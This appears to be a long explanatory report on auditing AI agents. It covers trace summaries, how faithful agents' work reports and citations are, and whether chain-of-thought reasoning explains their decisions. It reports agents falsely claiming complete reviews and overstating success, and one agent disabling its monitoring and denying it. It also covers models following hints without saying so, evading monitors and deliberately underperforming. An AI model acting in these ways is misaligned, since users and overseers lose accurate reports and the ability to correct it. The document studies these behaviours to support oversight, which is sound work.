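> The agent searched for third-quarter cloud invoices and checked related emails. It added invoices of $12,000 and $9,500, converted the total to euros at a rate of 0.92 and got €19,780. The arithmetic is correct.

Every sentence is true, and the trace supports all of them. A judge that checks only for unsupported statements would pass it, but the manager would still not know that an invoice is missing. A good summary takes more space:

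> The agent reported third-quarter cloud spending of €19,780. This leaves out one of the three invoices it found, for $8,500. Including it would bring the total to €27,600 (calculated for this summary). The agent added the other two invoices, for $12,000 and $9,500, and converted the total at 0.92 euros to the dollar. The invoice it left out is marked "disputed" and, according to an email, will be credited. The record does not show whether the supplier has issued the credit, or why the agent left the invoice out. No steps failed, but the agent did not check whether it had found every invoice, or whether the company counts disputed invoices as spending.

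The €27,600 is the most useful number for the manager, but it isn't in the trace. A narrator limited to the report couldn't add it. Ordinary software could calculate it, label it as a later calculation, and put it in the report before the narrator starts writing.

Even the good summary can only be faithful to the record. It mentions the email alongside the omission without stating that one caused the other. It could also include any reruns of model call 4, but those wouldn't show what happened inside the model either.

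### What a summary must keep

When an agent's context fills up, its harness may have a model summarise the run so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Studies of these summaries show what models tend to lose or distort, and suggest what a summary for a person needs to preserve.

A summary must keep exclusions, meaning anything the agent found and then left out that could change the result. It should give their size and any recorded reason. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users set in real programming sessions. The next working summary omitted 6% of the requests for features but 37% of the instructions about what was out of scope. An instruction to leave something alone differs from an invoice left out of a total, but both are easy to lose because they concern what isn't in the result.

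Listing every exclusion could fill the page again. For minor ones, a count with a link to the list is enough, such as "46 other pages read but not used". *Atlas* (2026), a tool for inspecting long research runs, groups the paths that the agent ruled out into a single tile and keeps the reason for closing each one.

The summary should include failed steps even if the agent recovered. If the rate service had returned an error and the agent had used 0.92 from memory, the answer would still be €19,780, but the manager would have good reason to check the rate. The writer should identify failures from the tool outputs, because *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's final report is "not a reliable proxy for its execution".

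A summary should make clear which statements are assumptions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, replaced agents' histories with summaries about a tenth as long, on tasks the agents had solved in all three previous runs. The agents then finished only 57% of the tasks on average, although a tight limit on further actions may explain some of the failures. In more than half of the failed runs that stopped early, the summary presented an open hypothesis as settled. Fox and colleagues found the same problem in clinicians' notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. In the finance run, "the invoice doesn't count as spending" is an assumption, so a summary shouldn't present it as a fact about the company's accounts.

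Unverified claims need a source. If the summary reads "an email says that the $8,500 will be credited" rather than "the $8,500 will be credited", the manager knows what to check. The summariser's own inferences also need a label. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes a user who wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. In the working summary, this became an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

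Min and Chen found that up to 3.4% of recorded identifiers and up to 67.7% of open to-do items had no source in tool outputs or earlier summaries. The larger figure overstates how much the model invented, because they didn't count the user's request as a source. Their remedy is to delete entries without a source. That suits a summary for an agent that might act on those entries, but a summary for an auditor should keep important inferences and label them as inferences.

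Software can prepare much of this before a model writes the summary. It can list tool calls that returned errors, and search results that the agent read but didn't use in any later calculation. A checker can then compare the finished summary with the list item by item, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical facts. For the finance run, one entry would be "invoice for $8,500, returned by the search, not in the calculator's expression", and the bad summary would fail on that entry.

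## How far to trust the agent's own report and citations

Most users see the agent's closing message, the sources it cites and, if they ask why it did something, its answer. The model that did the work writes all of these, and most users never see a summary that a separate system wrote from the trace. The model usually still has much of the run in its context, so it has the information for an accurate report, but its reports are often inaccurate.

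### Claims of complete reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, compares what agents reported reading with what they had read. The researchers gave agents five review tasks, each with a folder of files in which they had planted one to four defects. For each task, the agent had to write a one-page brief that included how it had scoped its review.

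| Task | Files | One of the planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores and returns full payment-card numbers |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | A fraud alarm triggers no response |
| Decision on whether to release payments software | 221 | A batch request checks permission only for the first account |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
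| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | A backup job fails but shows success |

Eight proprietary models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, ran in their companies' own command-line tools, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

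The researchers used software to search the tool outputs for lines that occur in only one file. One such line was enough to count the file as touched, so this measure can overstate how much the agents read. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. For runs that missed a file, a separate model judged whether the report disclosed the gap. When the researchers repeated the judgement eight times, 91% of the reports got the same verdict every time.

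Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of the reports on those runs, 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% admitted it. The researchers call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made an explicit false claim, while most of Grok 4.6's only omitted the gap. A reader who looks only for false statements would miss those omissions.

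When the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% when it touched every file. When it admitted a gap, its report at least warned the reader, but it missed even more defects (76.8%), probably partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to find.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited helper agents. With helpers, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of defects reported rose from 50% to 70%. The misleading share of the incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, but because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

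These rates don't apply to agents in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Reports on everyday programming

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and programming agents. They started with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or corrected it. They could classify 339 of these claims after comparing them with the record.

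| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version |

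The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. Many of these reports described real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a user who confirmed that the tests had run would have been wrongly reassured.

Collecting cases this way provides clear examples, but it may skew the proportions because every case needed a user who noticed the problem and an agent that admitted it. Users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more easily than a wrong explanation of an old error, so overstated success may be a smaller share of all problems than it is of the collected cases. The method also leaves out agents that never admit the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a monitoring tool from a program and then falsely denied it to the user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its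 AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample that didn't depend on complaints. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. Some of those claims may be true, because "unfaithful" includes claims that go further than the record supports. All the developers had chosen to publish their logs in public repositories, so the rate inside companies could be different.

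The same paper introduces FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the trace, claim by claim, looking for the four kinds of problem. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When asked only in general terms to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Yang and colleagues wrote the labels for this test themselves and acknowledge that the detector may share their errors. The detector can also be too strict. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't looked for it afterwards.

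### Why a report may be wrong

An agent may write a false report because the relevant information is no longer in its context. A trace that includes the model's context can show whether this happened. Lost context probably doesn't explain the false reports from the proprietary models in the September study, because the largest folder would have filled 76% of the smallest context window, and the other folders 27% or less. The researchers couldn't rule it out for the four open-weight models.

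Other false reports look like honest mistakes. In the proof task, some agents approved a faulty step after restating it in its correct form. They also reported that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that lacked it. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. Pushing to the wrong repository could also be an ordinary mix-up.

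Training may also reward the appearance of completion. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and if graders are given only a convincing final message, a false claim can score as high as finished work. OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But in the September study, the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete runs. The benefits of this training may not carry over to long reviews, or there may be another cause. For example, if the training tasks were so easy that the models always finished them, their claims of completion were always true, and training never penalised the habit of making them.

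A trace can't show whether a false statement in a report was an accidental error or a habit that training rewarded, because both can produce the same sentence even when the correct information is in the context. An operator might learn more by adding a list of the unopened files to the context and having the model write its report again. If the model still claims a complete review, accidental error is no longer a good explanation. If it discloses that it didn't open those files, the first report may have been an accidental error, although the list could also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. To test the effect of rewards directly, developers would have to train otherwise identical models with different graders.

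### Asking the agent to explain itself

An agent's answer to a follow-up question is another report, and it can be wrong for the same reasons as the first. It deserves more trust if the agent checked something before answering. When a user questioned the agent's count of 14 pending tasks, the agent listed the files again and corrected the count to ten, and anyone could check that list. In Yang and colleagues' cases, resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity.

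An agent's admission of error isn't proof either, because models tend to echo their users' views. If the finance manager writes "you got the exchange rate wrong, didn't you?", the agent may agree even though the rate is right. A request such as "list every invoice you found and say whether it is in the total" doesn't suggest an answer, and the manager can check the resulting list against the trace. If the manager asks why the agent left an invoice out, the answer is a declared edge, which needs a separate test.

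### Support and use

A citation may mean that a source supports a claim, or that the model used the source to produce it. Suppose the finance model had taken the rate of 0.92 from its training data and then cited the exchange-rate service, which happened to return the same number. The service would support the rate, but the model wouldn't have used it. The difference hardly matters to a manager who only wants to know whether the rate is right. But an operator who relies on the agent to pick up new rates needs to know whether it used the service, because a rate from the training data will soon be out of date.

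Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require both for a faithful citation. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents retrieved for the question. If s is a statement and A is the set of retrieved documents, a citation of document a for s is faithful when

- a is in A,
- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

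### Do the cited sources support the claims?

SourceCheckup, an earlier test of medical answers, checked whether the cited sources supported the answers' statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* summarises its finding that working links did not ensure that sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents first. The paper separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader plans to do.

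Research agents usually cite working, relevant pages, but those pages often don't support the specific facts they are cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Strict scoring may have lowered these figures, because software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures.

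More searching made the cited sources less likely to support the claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links stayed just as relevant, so a reader skimming the sources wouldn't notice the decline. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different sources when they have to combine many of them.

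An agent's citations appear to be more reliable when it is given more of each source's text. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent and found that the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58% when the agent was given 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400.

An unsupported citation doesn't mean that the agent invented the claim. Research systems often have several agents, with some searching, others writing notes, and an orchestrator assembling the report. A claim or its citation can go wrong at any of these steps. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace each faulty sentence back to the agent that introduced the fault, by comparing the sentence with that agent's own inputs:

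1. Find all the passages in the inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. Set aside passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. Look at the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is an uncited output. If the cited passages aren't enough, the citations are insufficient.

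In AI-Q, a research system from the chipmaker Nvidia, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator. About 31% of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. So most of the orchestrator's faulty sentences had a basis in its inputs, but a reader couldn't find it by following the citations. These figures are inexact because the method used to label the errors agreed with people on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

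Agents that summarised or extracted from one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled items, while the AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the notes with original excerpts. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5 percentage points.

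### Did the model use the source it cites?

Testing whether a model used a document it cites requires running the model again. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to a document shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same. They took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents, added each phrase to another document, and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited. They take this as evidence of post-rationalisation, in which a model produces an answer first and then matches a source to it.

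The effect was smaller when Khan and Bhuyan (2026) later tested a different model, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

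After words were added to a passage, citations moved to it for 14% to 15% of claims in two collections of Wikipedia questions, 9% in a third, and 3% in a collection based on web text. Without the added words, the model never cited the passage for those claims, so the words must have caused the change. A looser count would be misleading without this comparison. Among passages that the model already cited for another sentence, 79% to 90% are cited somewhere in the new answer, but 100% are cited when no words are added.

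Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web collection. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. But it gave the agents five fixed passages, so it doesn't show how they cite when they search for themselves.

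A citation may also move because the model is following the instruction to answer from the passages, and the passage it cites now contains the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and haven't checked by hand how often it happens. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not where the answer came from.

Changing the fact in the cited source is a more direct test. In the finance run, an operator could change the rate service's output from 0.92 to 0.95 and rerun model call 4. If the model used the service, the expression should contain 0.95, and the total for the same two invoices would be €20,425. If the expression still contains 0.92, the model probably got the rate from somewhere else. For an answer that draws on many passages, the operator could use ContextCite instead.

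### Checking a report claim by claim

Hirsch and colleagues check sentences against an agent's inputs, and Yang and colleagues propose questions for deciding whether to accept an agent's work. Together with the September study's measure of reading, these suggest a procedure that anyone with the trace can follow:

1. Split the report into claims that can be true or false separately. "I found and added all the invoices" contains two.
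2. Find the record for each claim. For an action this is the tool call, for a number the raw output, and for a citation the passage itself.
3. Check that the record concerns the same item, version and conditions as the claim.
4. For words such as "all", "every" and "done", list what the task covered and compare it with what the agent opened or changed.
5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, or going beyond the record. If the necessary record is missing, mark the claim as unresolved.
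6. Test stated reasons by rerunning the step, or mark them as untested.
7. Look for anything in the trace that would change the reader's decision but isn't in the report.

In a long report, it makes sense to first check the claims that determine whether someone pays, publishes or deploys something. A detector can suggest where to look, but someone should still check those claims if it flags nothing, since even FaithDetector missed 13% of the unfaithful ones.

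Suppose the manager asks the finance agent to explain its total and receives this reply:

> I found every cloud invoice for the quarter and added the approved ones. I converted the total at 0.92, the rate from the exchange-rate service. I left out one invoice because the supplier has credited it.

| Claim | What the trace contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found every invoice | One search that returned three invoices, and no check for others | Goes beyond the record |
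| It added some of the invoices | An expression with 12,000 and 9,500 | Supported |
| Those invoices were approved | No mention of approval | Goes beyond the record |
| It converted the total at 0.92 | The rate in the calculator's expression | Supported |
| The service supplied the rate | An output of 0.92 before model call 4 | Supported as a source; use untested |
| The supplier has credited the third invoice | An email saying that it will be credited | Goes beyond the record |
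| The credit is why the agent left it out | The email and the "disputed" mark, both in the context | Partly supported by the earlier reruns |

In those reruns, replacing the email had the largest effect, so the reply identifies roughly the right cause. But it describes a promised credit as completed and omits the smaller effect of the word "disputed". It also leaves out the size of the invoice, $8,500, an omission that the last step of the procedure would catch.

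## What the model's written reasoning shows about its decision

The agent gave its reply about the credited invoice only after it had a total. Written reasoning comes earlier. In model call 4 it might have read:

> There are three invoices. The email says the $8,500 will be credited, so I'll leave that one out. 12,000 + 9,500 = 21,500. Now convert to euros.

This looks like the missing part of the explanation. It gives a reason, and the model wrote that reason before the expression, so the model can't have made it up to satisfy the manager. The reason could also have affected the expression, because a model generates text one token at a time with everything it has already written in its context. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model calculates that the third side is 13 cm and writes this down,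 so it can read the 13 back when it adds the three sides.

But the sentence about the email is just another item in the context, like the email itself. The presence of either one doesn't show that the model relied on it.

### Reasoning that the model needs

A model produces each token with one pass through its network, which can do only a limited amount of computation. If a task takes more, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) uses a distinction that Scott Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025. Reasoning serves as computation when the model needs the text to reach its answer, and as rationalisation when the text justifies an answer the model has already settled on. When the reasoning is rationalisation, nothing forces the model's real reason to appear in the text.

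Researchers can check how much a model needs its written reasoning by having it answer questions with and without that reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, to find tasks that depend on reasoning. On questions about dates and business days, the model was right 93% of the time with written reasoning and 15% of the time without it.

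The same piece of reasoning can serve both purposes. Adding the invoices and converting the total takes several steps, so the text may carry results that the model needs. Deciding to leave out a disputed invoice takes no calculation, and a capable model could probably do it in one pass. The model therefore had the least need to write down that decision, although it matters most to the manager. Research on planted answers is consistent with this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which a planted answer that mainly affected the final response was harder to detect from the reasoning than a condition that shaped the intermediate steps.

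### Planting a hint

To find out whether reasoning leaves out a real influence, researchers first have to know that the influence was there, so they add one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer chosen at random.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
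4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The approach goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, such biases cut accuracy by as much as 36%, but the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

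Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using more explicit versions of Chen and colleagues' six kinds of hint. Five kinds added text to the prompt, and in 10,276 runs these led the model to switch to the suggested answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The share ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

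| Hint | Runs in which it changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data labelled as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
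| "Unauthorised access to the answer key shows this answer" | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures in the last column come from software that searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. This method and the judge disagree most about the professor, probably because they measure different things. The phrase search detects mentions of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion to reach its answer. A model can write "the professor says B, but let me check" and then argue for B on other grounds. Similarly, the finance model's reasoning could mention the email without giving it as the reason for leaving out the invoice.

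Young's procedure may make the reasoning look worse than it is. A model that is unsure between two options may switch on a second attempt regardless of the hint, in which case the hint had no influence to acknowledge. Acknowledgement rates also depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, nearly twice the share that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement.

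A rougher keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short, since the prompt asked the models to select one option. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

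### Changing the reasoning

A hint test can show that reasoning omits something, but not that the model used what the reasoning includes. For that, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes too. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried several such changes on Anthropic's Claude models in 2023. Applied to model call 4, they would look like this:

| Change | What the model reads before it writes the expression | What an unchanged expression would suggest |
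|---|---|---|
| Truncate | "There are three invoices." | The model didn't need the rest |
| Corrupt | "The email says the $8,500 is still owed, so I'll include it." | The text didn't determine which invoices the model added |
| Paraphrase | The same content in other words | The exact wording didn't matter, which is what one would hope |
| Replace with filler | Dots, or reasoning about something else | The content didn't matter |

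*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that truncating a model's written reasoning tests whether the model needs it, while corrupting the reasoning tests whether wrong reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues found that the effects varied widely between tasks.

Editing a step in a model's written reasoning gives results that are hard to interpret, whether or not the answer changes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that step the first time and found the answer another way once it was gone. If the answer does change, the edited text may have been so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved unpredictably.

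Liu and colleagues turn these changes into scores. Let p be the probability of the original answer given the original reasoning, and q its probability after the change. Then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q),

where q is the probability with no reasoning at all. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is close to zero if removing the reasoning makes no difference. Substantivity uses the same formula, but with reasoning from an unrelated task in place of the original. Paraphrasability reverses the sign, so it is negative when rewording the text makes the answer less likely.

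To test whether the scores could detect known faults, the researchers trained those faults into versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, another small model. They trained each version on three tasks, with 5,000 examples per task.

| Fault | How they produced it | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Training on normal reasoning | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Justifying a known answer | Putting the correct answer in the question | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |
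| Encoded reasoning | Replacing numbers and key words according to a codebook | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internal reasoning | Replacing the text with reasoning about another task | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |

The table gives the predictions. As training went on, the score designed to detect each fault moved away from its normal level, though the signal from paraphrasing faded later in training on one task. The success with known answers is limited evidence, because the correct answer was still in the question when the researchers removed the reasoning to calculate necessity, so the model could copy it. A model that settles on an answer by itself, as the finance agent might have, would be a harder test.

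The scores can also be a misleading measure of how much an answer depends on its reasoning. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.94, necessity is 0.72. If the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.05, necessity is only 0.62, even though the model would then rarely give the same answer. The scores are more useful for comparing versions of a model, which is how Liu and colleagues use them.

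Reading the reasoning more closely can't replace these tests. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions together with their answers and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. When they told it not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but seeing the answer had more influence on the model's choice of each next word. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it. The experiment shows that text can look more like a derivation while depending more on the conclusion. It doesn't show how often ordinary reasoning works backwards from an answer, because it was designed to produce training data.

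### Computation without a readable trace

A model may also compute something useful that never appears in its text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer artificial problems, such as multiplying four-digit numbers, without writing out any reasoning. Several did better when the same sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, came before every answer, even though it contained no information about the problems.

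Baherwani and colleagues conclude that models can do consequential computation that a reader can't see. Filler tokens may help by giving a model more passes in which to work, but that can't fully explain the effect, because in one test they helped even without access to the question. The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning, and nobody has shown that agents do this in ordinary work. Still, choosing two invoices out of three is much easier than multiplying four-digit numbers. If the finance model's reasoning had never mentioned the "disputed" mark, that would be only weak evidence that the mark had no effect.

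### Whether written reasoning counts as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue from results like these that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's output unless someone has tested that reasoning. They also argue that a model processes information in many parts of its network at once and may reach the same result by several routes. Its text sets out a single sequence of steps, so at best it describes one of those routes. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

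They also measured how often researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation anyway. They had GPT-4o sort the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, according to what the papers claimed. In 21.7%, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning to people as an explanation but didn't base a method or safety argument on it. The first group was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these numbers are small.

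This figure counts claims and doesn't show how many were wrong. GPT-4o saw at most 12,000 characters of each paper. The 21.7% also includes 3.1% that used reasoning for safety purposes such as detecting deception, which is close to Barez and colleagues' recommendation to keep using written reasoning to monitor models.

Monitoring means having a person or a program read a model's reasoning for signs that it is about to do something harmful. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued for monitoring in 2025 on the grounds that solving hard problems often requires a model to put its reasoning into words, even if its reasoning about easy ones is unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point that year, noting that current reasoning may be reliable only on tasks the model can't do without it.

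Dhoot and colleagues tested this idea on 11 models from six families, using science questions that each model could usually answer. Easy hints gave a wrong answer outright, while hard hints gave a calculation that led to one. All 11 models followed the easy hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. The rate of following an easy hint without mentioning it was 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, depending on the model. With hard hints, this gap fell to almost nothing for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hard hints but nearly always said so.

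Some models may have ignored the hard hints because they couldn't work them out, and the experiment can't separate that from reluctance to use them. It also showed that whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. Most models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points from it. Surprisingly, models usually mentioned a hint even when they could have worked it out silently. In every combination of model and puzzle type, they followed hints without mentioning them at most 30% of the time. That is good news for monitoring, but it means disclosure is partly a habit that training can change.

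There are signs that written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of how a model makes decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests of this kind, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". It also reports that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible and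 informative.

The argument from difficulty applies to fewer decisions if models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. Davies and Bearman warn that training can also make written reasoning less reliable, because penalising certain content in it can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing what it does.

The two sides accept most of the same findings. They differ mainly because monitoring and explanation require different things. Monitoring is worthwhile if the reasoning reveals some misconduct that the model's actions alone would not. OpenAI has said that its monitoring, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. An explanation of one result has to include its important causes. Suppose a model's reasoning gives the real reason in 70% of runs. Someone who monitors 1,000 runs will soon notice a common problem,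 but the finance manager has only one run and can't tell whether it is among the 70%.

Researchers also disagree about how much to trust written reasoning before it has been tested. Barez and colleagues would not treat it as an explanation until someone had tested that kind of reasoning in that kind of task. Those who emphasise that written reasoning can be necessary computation would trust it more if the task is hard.

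In the finance run, the argument from difficulty gives some reason to trust the arithmetic, because the model may have needed to write it down. It gives much less reason to trust the model's stated motive for leaving out an invoice.

A model could score well on monitorability and still give a poor account of why it made a decision. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability by how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. An agent that leaves out a disputed invoice may not be misbehaving, so the score may not measure how well its reasoning explains the omission.

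### Reasoning summaries

Most operators of commercial models can't read the full reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide states that reasoning tokens "are not visible via the API", the interface through which an operator's software calls the model. The tokens still take up space in the context, and operators pay for them. Operators can get a summary of the reasoning from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even the summary may be missing from a trace. OpenAI's software leaves it out unless the operator asks for it, according to a reply to *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* on the company's developer forum. Another thread there, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, concerns summaries that were missing even when operators had asked for them. A reply describing OpenAI's internal position called this expected behaviour for the older o3 models under some conditions,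 particularly when a request included tools, as agents' requests nearly always do.

A summary is new text that the provider's software generates from the reasoning, so it can omit details, as any summary can. The same reply refers to a "reasoning summary pipeline", which OpenAI had improved for its GPT-5 models. For model call 4, the summary might read: "Reviewing the invoices and related emails, then calculating the total in euros." That is accurate but omits the sentence about leaving out the $8,500.

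An operator can't compare the summary with the original reasoning to see what was left out. The usage data gives the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI says can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A two-sentence summary of 20,000 tokens leaves out a lot, but the token count doesn't show what is missing.

The summary also interferes with the tests. If an operator plants a hint and the summary doesn't mention it, the operator can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summariser dropped it. Truncating or paraphrasing the summary would test nothing, because the model didn't write its answer from the summary. This is one reason researchers such as Young use open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host its open-weight models to return the full reasoning by default, and notes that OpenAI's own hosted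 models don't offer this.

Developers have reasons to withhold the text. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could use it to train their own models and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They propose instead giving access to qualified outsiders, who could check a developer's published figures. An auditor with this access could also compare summaries with the reasoning behind them, which an ordinary operator can't do.

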